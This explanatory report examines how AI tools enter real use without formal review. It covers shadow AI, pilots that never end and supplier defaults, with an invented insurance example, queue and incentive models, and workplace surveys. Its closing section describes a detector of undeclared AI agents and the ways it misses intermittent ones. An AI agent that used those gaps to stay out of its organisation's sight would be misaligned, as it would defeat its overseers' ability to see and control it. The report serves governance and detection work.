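# How experimental AI tools come into real use without formal approval

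## Prototypes, pilots, gates and real use

Organisations usually require new software to pass a review before anyone relies on it. A bank may want its security team to examine a program before it can access customers' accounts, and a government department may want a privacy assessment. AI tools face the same reviews and often extra ones, yet many come into daily use without passing any. For example, an employee tries a chatbot on a real document and keeps using it, or a three-month trial is still running two years later. Software suppliers add AI features to programs that customers approved long ago, and AI companies use unreleased models in their own offices.

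A *prototype* is a version built to find out whether an idea works, and nobody should depend on it. *How the alpha phase works*, the British government's guide for teams that build public digital services, describes a period of six to eight weeks in which a team tests its riskiest assumptions. For the voter registration service, the risky assumption was that it could connect to the systems of more than 400 local councils. The code only has to be good enough to test ideas, the public should have no access to it, and the team should expect to throw it away.

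A *pilot* is a trial with real users or real data that its organisers intend to keep small and short. The rough British equivalent is the private beta. *How the beta phase works* describes this as a stage in which a limited number of invited people use the service, and the team must pass an assessment before opening it to everyone. If the new service replaces an old one, the old one keeps running until the new one is fully live, so users can fall back on it.

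Engineers say a tool is in *production* when people or decisions depend on it. A tool that reaches production without anyone approving it for that use is a *de facto production system*.

A *gate* is a required review or test that a tool must pass before a specified kind of use may begin. Gates often come in a series. *Service assessments*, from Britain's environment department, Defra, lists formal gates at the end of the prototype stage, between private and public beta, and before the service goes live. A *bypass* is use that begins without the required gate, whether through ignorance, relabelling, an exception or defiance.

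*Shadow IT* is technology that people use for work without the knowledge or approval of their organisation's IT function. Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019), in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, distinguish it from *business-managed IT*, which a business unit runs openly and in agreement with the IT function, though the technology may be identical. *Shadow AI* is shadow IT in which the tool is an AI system or feature. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) quotes a similar definition, "the unsanctioned use of AI systems outside approved governance frameworks".

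### What a gate checks

The fullest public list of practices that must be in place before AI is used comes from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies. OMB has set out these practices for agencies in memos under two administrations (Friedler and Selbst, 2026, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*). The current memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), applies them to "high-impact" uses, meaning those that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

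Pre-deployment testing covers accuracy and should reflect the real-world outcomes an agency expects. An agency that cannot see inside a supplier's model has to test it from outside, for instance by sending it queries and observing the answers. A written impact assessment covers privacy, legal duties and data quality. Someone in the agency who took no part in the development then reviews the assessment, and a named person signs to accept the risk, which settles ownership at least on paper. Agencies must also provide a fail-safe where practicable and safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply. The AI rules leave the separate approval process for computer security in place.

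Gates for ordinary software overlap with this list but focus more on reliability. British assessors may ask how a team keeps users' data safe and what happens to users if the service goes down. At Google, a group of launch engineers audits new products and signs off on those it judges safe. The checklist themes in Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* include single points of failure, outside suppliers, and documenting any manual work that keeps the service running.

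### Real use is a matter of dependence

All these checks need a trigger, usually a launch. Google defines a launch as new code that makes an "externally visible change" to an application, and by that definition it has sometimes had up to 70 launches a week. The definition suits public products, but a tool that three hundred employees use every day and no customer sees would never count as launched.

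Most federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) counts a use as operational once it is "actively authorized or utilized" in support of the agency's work, which includes tools that people use without authorisation. Research is mostly exempt from the list, but not if the AI already controls or significantly influences a decision about individuals. Whether AI counts as high-impact also depends on its role in decisions. It does if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects, for example on someone's access to insurance or credit, even if a human oversees that decision.

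The first sign of real use is that people consider the tool's output when making decisions. An observer could look for at least three other signs.

An experimental tool can come into real use when other people build on it. Someone writes a report or a second program that uses its output, perhaps without telling the tool's maker. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), managers and specialists at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services described their experience of unapproved AI. One described staff who had built their own systems for searching documents with a language model. The organisation found out only when the builders wanted to share them. Once a tool is shared, other people begin to depend on it. Sharing may also give those in charge their first chance to notice the tool.

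Another sign is that stopping the tool would disrupt work, though people are poor judges of this in advance. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users of chatbots in South Korea to give them up for four working days. Some participants postponed or dropped tasks, and many had underestimated how long the work would take unaided. Six of the ten were students, and the researchers had screened for dependence, so the study can't show how common such dependence is, but it does show that dependence can become apparent when people stop using the tool.

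Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 was a much larger interruption. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries, and estimated that Italian output fell by around half for two business days and then recovered. The size of that fall is doubtful, since the ban had no systematic effect on the overall output of more experienced developers. Even if the estimate is right, a two-day dip suggests that people could replace the habit fairly quickly.

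The last sign is that nobody checks the output any more, though the evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic, an AI company, studied how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong, though The Decoder describes this increase as small. These users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for problems, which is still a form of checking.

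People can also depend on a tool and still check its output. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 software practitioners, distinguishes dependence, in which a tool has become part of the routine because it is useful, from overreliance, in which people trust it more than its abilities justify. Respondents mostly described dependence and said they still checked what the models produced. The fact that people still check a tool is therefore no evidence that it isn't in real use, although it is good evidence of real use when they stop.

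### Five routes past a gate

Tools get past a gate in at least five ways:

- Staff adopt an outside product, or put an approved one to a new purpose, without asking anybody.
- A pilot continues after it has served its purpose.
- A supplier switches on an AI feature in software that the customer has already approved.
- A label such as "preview" or "experimental" moves a release outside the rule that would otherwise apply.
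- A decision-maker overrules the review or cuts it short, often under *schedule pressure*, meaning a deadline, launch date or rival's move that makes delay costly.

The people who run the gate know about a tool when a decision-maker overrules them, but not when staff adopt it quietly.

There are good reasons to treat pilots leniently, since a trial is partly how an organisation learns whether a tool would pass review. OMB exempts pilots from its minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer has certified them. People who may interact with the AI should also be able to opt in or out where possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where it can. The annual inventory has weaker checks on pilots. OMB asks for a pilot's start date but not an end date, and its questions about testing, impact assessment and independent review apply only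 to fully deployed high-impact uses, so an agency that leaves a tool's status at "pilot" never has to answer them there.

When AI tools arrive through a supplier, the customer gets an opt-out and a deadline for using it. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) told administrators that models run by OpenAI would become available in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. The setting was off on 9 July and would turn on automatically on 24 July unless they objected. Anthropic's models had been introduced in a similar way that January for most commercial customers outside Europe. According to UC Today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot to Enable Anthropic Models by Default*, customers did not need a new assessment of the supplier, because their existing agreement with Microsoft covered it. An administrator who reads such a notice in time can still hold a review, but the feature arrives even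 if nobody reads it. Some customers have reversed the default. The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) reports that the Parliament disabled built-in AI features on work devices after its IT department concluded that it could not guarantee their safety.

Officials can sometimes overrule a review lawfully. Under OMB's rules, a chief AI officer may waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver within 30 days and certify it again every year. Such a waiver is still a bypass in the sense used here, but it leaves a record of who granted it, which the other routes often do not.

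### The claims assistant: an invented example

In this invented case, an insurance company requires any automated system that affects how it handles customers' claims to pass a review before going live. The company also pays for a general-purpose chatbot, which it has approved for drafting letters and summarising documents.

A claims handler and a data analyst write instructions for the chatbot to read each incoming claim and put it in one of three queues: pay quickly, send to an adjuster, or look for fraud. They try it on fifty old claims and it does well. At this point it is a harmless prototype. In the second week they run it on new claims and check every result by hand. That makes it a pilot, although they have set no size limit or end date. In the sixth week they share it with their team of twelve.

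Then a storm brings in a month's claims in four days, and the team copes better than other teams, which ask for the assistant too. Six months after the first test, the whole department uses it, and the manager has moved the two people who sorted claims by hand to other work. One Tuesday the analyst's account expires, and by lunchtime several hundred claims are still unsorted.

A gate could have applied at several points before that Tuesday.

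| Moment | Gate that could have applied | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Week 2: the first live claims | Privacy review of a new use of customer data | The company had approved the chatbot, and both employees already had access to the claims |
| Week 6: the team gets access | IT's check on new software | Sharing a set of instructions installs nothing, so IT received no request |
| Month 3: finance builds a weekly forecast on the queue counts | Finance's check on its data sources | The numbers came in a colleague's spreadsheet and looked like any others |
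| Month 4: handlers stop checking the sorting | A test of accuracy | Each handler stopped at a different time, and nobody decided anything |
| Month 6: the manager moves the two sorters | The review before going live | The manager saw a staffing decision, and nobody had ever announced a launch |

By the sixth month the company shows every sign of depending on the assistant, which is now a de facto production system. It became one through both staff adoption and a pilot that never ended. Nobody defied a rule or hid anything. A manager in the Australian interviews described much the same situation, in which employees used "approved technology with data they have approved access to" for purposes that nobody had assessed. If the two employees had told the IT function in week six and agreed on who would look after the assistant, it would have become business-managed IT, and a review would have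 taken little effort. In month six a review is harder because there is a backlog and nobody is left to sort claims by hand. Reviewers would also have to start by finding out how often the assistant is wrong, which nobody at the company knows.

### Kinds of evidence

Real cases rarely come with a timeline like this one, and each kind of evidence about them has limits. Surveys can reach thousands of workers, but they rely on people to report their own rule-breaking, and companies that sell a remedy sometimes fund them. Interviews and field studies explain how a tool spread, but their findings depend on who agreed to talk. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues acknowledge that their senior interviewees may have missed what frontline staff do. Usage logs record behaviour directly but usually don't show what depended on the output.

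Product histories suffer from survivorship bias because few people write about prototypes that were quietly dropped. Most case reports begin with a failure or a leak, so they leave out unapproved tools that caused no trouble. Companies' accounts of their own reviews describe how the company wants the process to work. Accident investigators often have documents and testimony that no other researcher could get, but they already know the outcome, which makes warnings look clearer than they did at the time. Experimenters can vary a deadline while holding everything else constant, but their participants usually spend an hour or two on a task with little at stake.

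## Theories of why people go round a review

The four main explanations for why people go round a review come from research on office security, the mathematics of queues, the study of industrial accidents, and economics. Each suggests a different remedy, so an organisation that wants fewer people to go round its reviews needs some idea of which explanation applies.

### The cost of waiting

Someone who has a useful tool and waits for a review loses the time that the tool would have saved. Someone who uses it anyway risks a penalty. Bypass pays the user when

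v × W > p × S

where v is the number of hours the tool saves each week, W is the wait in weeks, p is the chance of getting caught, and S is the penalty converted into hours. The left side is the cost of waiting and the right side is the expected cost of going ahead.

Suppose the claims assistant from the invented example saves its makers 5 hours a week. They have a 5% chance of getting caught if they skip the review, and the penalty would be as bad for them as losing 200 hours. The expected penalty is 0.05 × 200 = 10 hours. They lose 5 hours for each week they wait, so they come out ahead by skipping the review if it would take more than two weeks. If the company doubled the chance of catching them to 10%, they would wait up to four weeks. By this reasoning, the more time a tool saves, the shorter the wait its makers will accept. If the assistant saved 20 hours a week and the chance of getting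 caught were still 5%, they would wait only half a week.

Rational-choice theory assumes that people weigh costs against benefits. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020), a literature review, describes how researchers apply the theory to security rules. In their account, an employee's attitude depends on the benefit of complying, the cost of complying and the cost of not complying.

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) presents a well-known version. Based on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies, it argues that a company should manage its staff's willingness to follow security rules like a financial budget, because it can run out. According to Sasse's lecture slides, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, the perceived burden of a rule matters more than the measured burden, and the burden accumulates from one task to the next. The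 inequality treats each decision separately, but under a budget, an employee who already spends half an hour a day logging in may skip a review that would have seemed reasonable on its own.

Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *“Comply or Die” Is Dead*, later studied a large energy company through 126 interviews and a survey of 1,256 employees. In one survey question, a team has a deadline, some members can't open the files they need, and arranging access takes about a week. The most popular answer, at 32.6%, was to email the restricted files to the team's whole mailing list. The same people rated this as the second riskiest option. In their comments, most described missing the deadline as a definite and severe loss, and a security breach as only a possibility. But all four available answers broke the rules, so the question can't show how many people would have waited. The interviews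 are better evidence. Half the employees reported sharing passwords with colleagues who lacked access, because they said getting permissions changed "would take ages".

In practice the expected penalty may be tiny. Kirlappos and colleagues found that organisations rarely carry out the sanctions they threaten. At one company they mention, breaking any of the main security rules is grounds for instant dismissal, but enforcing this would mean dismissing half the workforce every month. If the chance of getting caught in the claims example fell from 5% to 0.5%, the expected penalty would be one hour, and the time saved by going round the review would outweigh it after a single working day.

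If waiting is the cause, bypass should become rarer when reviews get faster. But the inequality applies only to people who know a review exists and can pass it. Some employees at the energy company misunderstood the risk, for instance by believing that nobody could recover files they had deleted from a USB stick. Others could not comply because the encrypted drives the company supplied were too small. A shorter wait would not have helped either group. The inequality also leaves out the possibility of refusal. An employee who expects a refusal risks losing the tool permanently, and applying would alert the people who might object.

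### Review queues

The wait depends partly on how busy the reviewers are. In the simplest model, one team reviews requests one at a time, in the order they arrive. Requests arrive independently and at random, averaging λ a week. The team completes an average of μ reviews a week when busy, and review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. Nobody gives up waiting, and both rates stay constant long enough for the queue to settle. The mean time from request to decision is then 1/(μ − λ) weeks if λ is smaller than μ; otherwise, the backlog grows without limit.

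For a team that can complete 10 reviews a week, the formula gives these results:

| Requests a week | Share of the time the team is busy | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 weeks |
| 9 | 90% | 1 week |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 weeks |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 weeks |

The average review takes only half a working day, so applicants spend nearly all of this time waiting for their turn. Requests sometimes come in bunches, and the team needs spare time to catch up afterwards. It can't save the idle hours from a quiet week for a busy one. A little extra capacity therefore helps a great deal. With 9.9 requests a week, a team that could complete 10.5 reviews a week instead of 10 would cut the mean time from ten weeks to less than two.

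In the claims example, bypassing the review is worthwhile once the wait exceeds two weeks, which happens when this team receives more than 9.5 requests a week. A rise of a few per cent in requests could therefore take a company from almost no bypass to a lot of it, even if staff attitudes and penalties stayed the same.

When people go round the review, the queue gets shorter for everyone else. Suppose staff come up with 12 tools a week and everybody faces the same costs as the makers of the claims assistant. Each week, about 9.5 tools would join the queue and the other 2.5 would go round it. The reviewers would see a steady two-week wait and might well conclude they were coping. In practice, costs differ, and the people whose tools save the most time would go round the review first, so the reviewers would mostly see the less useful tools.

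AI increases the number of requests because it reduces the effort of building a prototype, which used to put many people off. The best data on this come from software development, where a *pull request* is a proposed change to a program's code that usually waits for somebody to review it. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) quotes the maintainers of Ghostty, an open-source program, who wrote that AI agents had eliminated "the natural effort-based backpressure" on low-effort contributions. The paper also cites Faros AI, which sells analytics software and compared records from 22,000 developers between the periods when their organisations used AI least and most. The median time in review was more than five times as long in the high-AI periods, and the number of pull requests merged without any review was 31.3% higher.

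The longer waits and increased bypass match what the queue formula and the inequality predict. But Treude and Baltes point out that some developers now review changes in conversations with an AI agent, which pull-request records don't capture, so part of the rise in unreviewed changes may not be real.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output of merged pull requests. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The company made up the difference with AI reviewers and, later, automatic approval. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, which is evidence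 against a sudden drop in quality, though this measure could miss slower damage.

The company's management chose to change the review gate, which the queue model does not account for. The model treats the speed of review as fixed, but reviewers under pressure can look less closely, and managers can redefine what counts as a review. AI-written work may also slow reviewers down. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review when the code was written by AI. A study at one company found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes there took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge.

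Developers can't easily bypass Apple's App Store review, so extra submissions ought to lengthen the queue. According to 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps*, Apple said in spring 2026 that it was processing more than 200,000 submissions a week in an average of 1.5 days. Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026) reports that by October the number was 378,000 a week and the average was still 1.5 days. Apple had automated more of the process and given priority to updates of existing apps. Yet several game studios told Mobilegamer.biz that they were waiting weeks, and the delays seemed to affect mainly new apps. Both accounts could be accurate, since minor updates take an average of 14 hours and could hold the overall average down. An organisation that tracks only its average waiting time could likewise overlook long waits for new tools, and those waits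 are the most likely to tempt people to bypass review.

More AI-written work does not always mean less review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The share of merged agent-written changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. They also warn that the choice of method can reverse such findings. Agent-written changes get more or less independent review than human-written ones depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author.

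### Small steps and the missing trigger

In the theories described so far, somebody decides to skip the review. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argued that unsafe practice often develops without any such decision. Rasmussen, who studied industrial safety at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The company goes out of business past the first, the workload becomes unacceptable past the second, and the work becomes unsafe past the third. People constantly try small variations in how they work. Managers push them towards cheaper methods (a "cost gradient"), and the workers themselves favour easier ones (an "effort gradient"). Under both pressures, work tends to drift towards the safety boundary.

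People may not notice the drift, because well-designed systems have several layers of protection, and breaching one has no visible effect as long as the others hold. The safety of one person's shortcut also depends on shortcuts that people elsewhere have taken. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for the ship's design, its cargo, its passengers and its timetable had each tried to save money in their own area, and none of them could see the combined effect. A related idea is the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept a repeated departure from its own standards as normal.

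The insurance company's handlers could drift in the same way. A handler who stops checking the assistant's sorting may rely on the adjusters to catch mistakes, while the adjusters assume somebody has tested the assistant.

Drift is especially hard to catch when a launch triggers the review. Suppose a company requires a review before any launch, and everyone agrees that giving a tool to fifty people at once is a launch but showing it to one more colleague is not. A tool that gains one user every working day will have about 250 users after a year without a launch. The trigger depends on how many people get the tool at once, but the harm from a mistake depends on how many people rely on it in total. A rule that required a review at the twentieth user would apply to this tool after four weeks. But somebody would have to count the users, which is difficult when the tool is a set of instructions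 that colleagues copy from one another.

*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna et al., 2026) describes a similar gap in software companies, where experiments "graduate to production features" although nobody has registered them as AI systems. A list that relies on developers to declare their own systems will miss these. The paper proposes a design for software that searches a company's monitoring records for undeclared AI, but it does not establish how often the problem occurs. Such software might miss instructions that employees paste into an approved chatbot, unless the company also monitors those conversations.

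Apple faces a version of this problem because it reviews a fixed copy of each app. Some AI coding apps can generate and run new functions after Apple has approved them, without a new submission. Apple's rules forbid apps from running code that changes their features this way. According to The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple’s App Store, and Apple is fighting back*, Apple removed one such app, Anything, in March 2026 after blocking its updates for months. Apple can enforce the ban because it controls what the store offers, whereas an employer has less control over what its staff type into a chatbot.

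If tools come into real use through small steps, faster reviews should make little difference, since nobody applies for a review. Users should also struggle to name the day real use began. Rasmussen recommended making the boundary of safe operation visible to the people who work near it. He thought that safety campaigns only help while somebody keeps up the pressure, and that people tend to use up any extra margin designers add.

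This account is hard to refute because almost any accident looks like the end of a long drift once investigators trace it backwards. Rasmussen drew on disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, while cases in which people drifted for a while and then corrected themselves rarely lead to an inquiry. The account also does not fit a tool that arrives all at once, as when a supplier switches on an AI feature for a whole company.

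### Divided costs

Economists explain unsafe systems differently. Anderson and Moore argue in *The Economics of Information Security* that incentives are becoming as important as technical design in making systems dependable. Failures are likely when the people who could prevent them are not the ones who would suffer from them. For instance, hospital directors and insurers choose medical records systems, but patients lose their privacy if the system is bad.

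The inequality for waiting includes the user's time and the user's penalty but leaves out the effects on everyone else. Suppose the claims assistant saves each of twelve handlers 5 hours a week, or 60 hours in total, but also sends 20 honest claims a week to the fraud queue, and each mistake makes a customer spend 5 hours on phone calls and letters. The customers lose 100 hours a week, so the assistant wastes more time than it saves. The team still saves 60 hours a week and has good reason to keep using it.

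Applicants also delay one another. When a team that can complete 10 reviews a week receives 9.5 requests a week, an additional request waits two weeks on average. Someone who submits a trivial prototype experiences only that wait, but their request also adds about 38 weeks to other applicants' combined waiting time, because it can delay everyone behind it until the team next clears the queue. (In the queue model, this figure is λ/(μ − λ)².)

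Reviewers also have lopsided incentives. Delaying a launch means a missed date and an annoyed manager, but nobody can be sure that a reviewer has prevented a failure. This gives reviewers a reason to approve things quickly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. But heavier workloads could explain that change without any fear of blame.

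The division between a team and its employer is not always clear. Employees at the energy company believed their employer would rather they broke a security rule than let work "grind to halt", and managers gave similar answers in the survey. Kirlappos and colleagues conclude that organisations set high targets for both productivity and security and leave staff to resolve the conflict. The employer may therefore reward staff for a bypass even if its policy forbids it.

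Teams may go round a review because the harm from a failure would fall on other people. If so, bypass should be more common where outsiders bear the harm, and a company could reduce it by making the team answer for that harm. But incentives can also make reviewers too strict. A reviewer who signs the form may fear a public failure more than complaints about delay, and so hold everything up. Differences in who bears the harm can explain both careless reviews and slow ones, so the theory predicts little until one knows which mistake the organisation punishes.

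### Telling the explanations apart

All four causes can operate in the same organisation, but they should leave different traces:

| Main cause | What an observer should find | What should reduce bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting | Users knew about the review, and the tools that save most time go round it most often | Faster reviews or a higher chance of a penalty |
| Review queues | Bypass rises steeply when the review team is almost fully busy | A little more capacity, or fewer trivial requests |
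| Small steps | Users never applied, even where reviews are quick, and can't say when real use began | A trigger that depends on total use |
| Divided costs | Bypass is more common where customers or other departments bear the harm | Making the team that uses the tool pay for the harm |

A company could investigate why people avoid review by offering every team one that takes two days. If waiting was the main obstacle, people who already use unapproved tools should come forward. If few do, the company could interview the others to find out whether they had ever thought their tool needed a review. People who knew about the review and still stay away probably expect a refusal, or have little to lose if the tool goes wrong.

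Queues are harder to isolate as a cause because people who bypass the review make the queue shorter. A short queue may mean that reviewers are keeping up or that most people have stopped applying, so an investigator has to count the tools in use as well as the applications. Comparing busy and quiet periods would also help. If the queue model is right, a few extra requests should have little effect when reviewers have plenty of spare time and a large effect when they have almost none.

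The cause can also change over a single tool's life. The two employees who built the claims assistant never applied for a review, so a long wait can't have put them off in the second week. Small steps explain their behaviour better. By the sixth month the whole department depends on the assistant and would lose hundreds of hours if it were suspended for even a two-week review. A manager who learns about the missing review at that point has a strong reason to put it off, which the two employees did not have at the start.

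## How many workers use unapproved AI

Most available figures come from surveys that ask workers whether they use AI tools their employer has not approved. Results published in 2025 and 2026 range from about a quarter of workers to more than two thirds.

The largest study is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). According to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, it covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, though only those with jobs answered the questions about work.

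Technology companies sponsored several of the other surveys. 1Password, which sells password and access software, published *The Access-Trust Gap* (2025). The British figures come from Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* describes a survey by the computer maker Lenovo, and IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) describes one by BlackFog, a security company. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* covers a survey by Cybernews, a cybersecurity news site.

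| Survey | Who answered | Question or published wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Employees who use AI, in 47 countries | "At your work, how often have you…" used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines | 44% at least rarely |
| Same survey | Same group | Same question, about avoiding revealing the use of AI tools | 61% at least rarely |
| Lenovo, in HCAMag | 6,000 full-time staff of organisations with at least 1,000 workers, in 12 countries | Use AI outside the oversight of IT teams | Between one fifth and one third |
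| 1Password | 5,200 office workers in six countries | Have used AI applications that their company had not purchased or approved | 27% |
| Microsoft | 2,003 UK employees | Have used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | 71% ever, 51% every week |
| BlackFog, in IT Brief New Zealand | 2,000 UK and US staff of companies with more than 500 employees | Use AI tools at work that their employer has not approved | 49% |
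| Cybernews, in Journal of Accountancy | More than 1,000 US employees | Use AI tools that their company has not formally approved | 59% overall, 93% of executives and senior managers |

### Why the answers differ

Differences between countries explain little of the range. 1Password found that 28% of British employees had used unapproved AI tools, while Microsoft found 71%. In the United States, 1Password's figure was 25% and Cybernews's was 59%. The surveys must differ in what they measured or whom they sampled.

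The surveys differ partly in how often someone must use an unapproved tool to be counted. Microsoft's figure falls by 20 points when it includes only weekly users instead of everyone who has ever used such a tool. The Melbourne figure of 44% includes 13% who said they broke the rules "rarely", so 31% did so at least sometimes. These percentages exclude the 27% of employees who never use AI at work. Among all employees, about 23% broke the rules at least sometimes, roughly half the published figure.

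Surveys also differ in what they count as breaking the rules. In the Cybernews survey, 59% of employees used tools their company had not formally approved, but only 10% of all respondents said their company strictly prohibited this. Of those who used unapproved tools, 57% said their direct manager knew and supported it. Many of these people were using AI that nobody had reviewed, but they weren't really defying their employer.

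The Melbourne question has the opposite problem, because someone can break a policy with an approved tool, for instance by giving it confidential data, or use an unapproved tool at a company that has no policy. Only 40% of employees in that survey said their employer had a policy or guidance on generative AI.

Some people can't answer accurately because they don't know what their employer has approved. In the Melbourne survey, 56% of AI users had at some point used a tool at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. BlackFog found that 34% of respondents used the free version of a tool that their company had approved. This use is unapproved if the approval covered only the paid version, but an employee may have no reason to know whether it did.

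Survey results also depend heavily on who is in the sample. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* reports a survey by the technology company TrustedTech in which 65% of decision-makers used unapproved AI, compared with 31% of other employees. At those rates, the overall figure would be 38% if one in five respondents were decision-makers and 51% if three in five were. 1Password's sample is unusual in another way, because 1,901 of its 5,200 respondents worked in IT or security.

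The sponsors stand to gain from high figures. Microsoft, which sells "enterprise-grade AI", argues in its announcement that only such AI gives organisations the security they need. BlackFog sells software that stops data from leaving a company. But 1Password has much the same incentive and published one of the lowest figures, so commercial interest can't explain the whole range. It may have more effect on which result a company puts in the headline.

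Respondents may also understate their use of unapproved AI. The Melbourne survey was anonymous, but its researchers expected some people to hide behaviour that looks bad. 1Password points out that people often forget tools that run in a web browser, because they don't think of them as apps.

I estimate from these figures that somewhere between a fifth and a half of office workers regularly used unapproved AI in 2025. The definitions differ too much for me to average the results or say whether the share has risen since.

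The surveys are even weaker evidence about bans. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that breaches of policy were more common among AI users whose employer had banned generative AI (67%) than among those whose employer had no policy (33%), and suggested that bans may be ineffective. But this comparison leaves out people who stopped using AI because of a ban. If a ban persuaded 90 out of 100 users to stop, the remaining ten would all be breaking the rule, so a survey of users would find a violation rate of 100% even though the ban had mostly worked. In the TrustedTech survey, nearly a third of employees said they would keep using AI tools despite a ban and possible disciplinary action. If they meant it, a ban would reduce use considerably without ending it.

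### The claim about 90% of companies

*The ‘shadow AI economy’ is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports a much higher number from Project NANDA, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The group found that employees at more than 90% of companies regularly use personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies have bought official subscriptions.

The 90% is a share of companies, and a company can count even if only a few of its employees use such tools. Suppose a company has *n* employees and each uses a personal AI tool with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

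1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of a company's 50 employees independently has a 5% chance of using unapproved AI, the chance that at least one does is 92%. With 1,000 employees, a chance of one in 400 for each gives about the same result. In practice colleagues copy one another, so users would cluster in some companies, and the overall share of workers would have to be higher to produce the same figure. Even so, almost any share of workers is compatible with 90% of companies having at least one user.

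The project reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. These respondents can report that some of their staff use personal tools, but they cannot easily count how many do. Some employers may also allow personal accounts, so even the share of companies with unapproved use could be lower than 90%.

### Evidence from computers

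*Detecting Shadow AI* cites a software vendor's data from nearly 10,000 developers' computers. About half the developers had installed at least one MCP server, a small program that gives an AI agent access to files or other tools, and 43% ran two or more AI coding programs. Some of these programs may have been approved, and developers use AI more than most workers. The vendor also estimates that security teams know about only a third of the AI in use at their organisations, but the estimate covers only organisations that had bought the vendor's discovery software.

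The paper, from November 2026, presents Agent Detector, a free Windows program that searches for AI agents, meaning software in which a language model chooses actions that other programs carry out on the user's computer. Every hour, it checks installed software, settings, traces of past use, running programs and network connections against a list of 39 AI tools and 184 addresses of AI services. It does not read prompts or conversations, and it shows users a notice instead of blocking their tools.

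An employee can write an agent in a few dozen lines of code, and it won't appear on any list of products. To find such agents, Agent Detector looks for a program that is connected to a known AI service and has also started a shell, a program that runs commands. A simple chat program meets only the first condition. Ordinary software often meets the second, since installers and code editors run commands while connected to the internet.

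The developers tested Agent Detector on one laptop with 12 imitation agents and 9 ordinary tasks. Three of the ordinary tasks were copies of the agents that contacted a service with no AI. They repeated the tests five times and compared the program with simpler methods:

| Method | Agents found, out of 12 | False alarms, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Any internet connection plus a shell, for programs that run scripts | 9 | 4 |
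| Any internet connection plus a shell, for all programs | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

These results held in most of the five runs. Agent Detector found two of the agents in only three runs, and it found 11 of the 12 when the developers repeated the tests with administrator rights. The developers had also corrected the program after earlier versions failed some of the same tests. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of agents found runs from 74% to 100%. The program raised no false alarms in nine tasks, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in three.

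The tests favoured Agent Detector because each scan took place within seconds of an agent starting. The developers also scanned at 40 random moments while an agent that connected only from time to time was working, and Agent Detector found it 15 times. If an agent like this worked for ten minutes a day, it would be running during an hourly scan about one day in six. The program would therefore detect it roughly one day in sixteen, so a count over a single day would miss most such agents.

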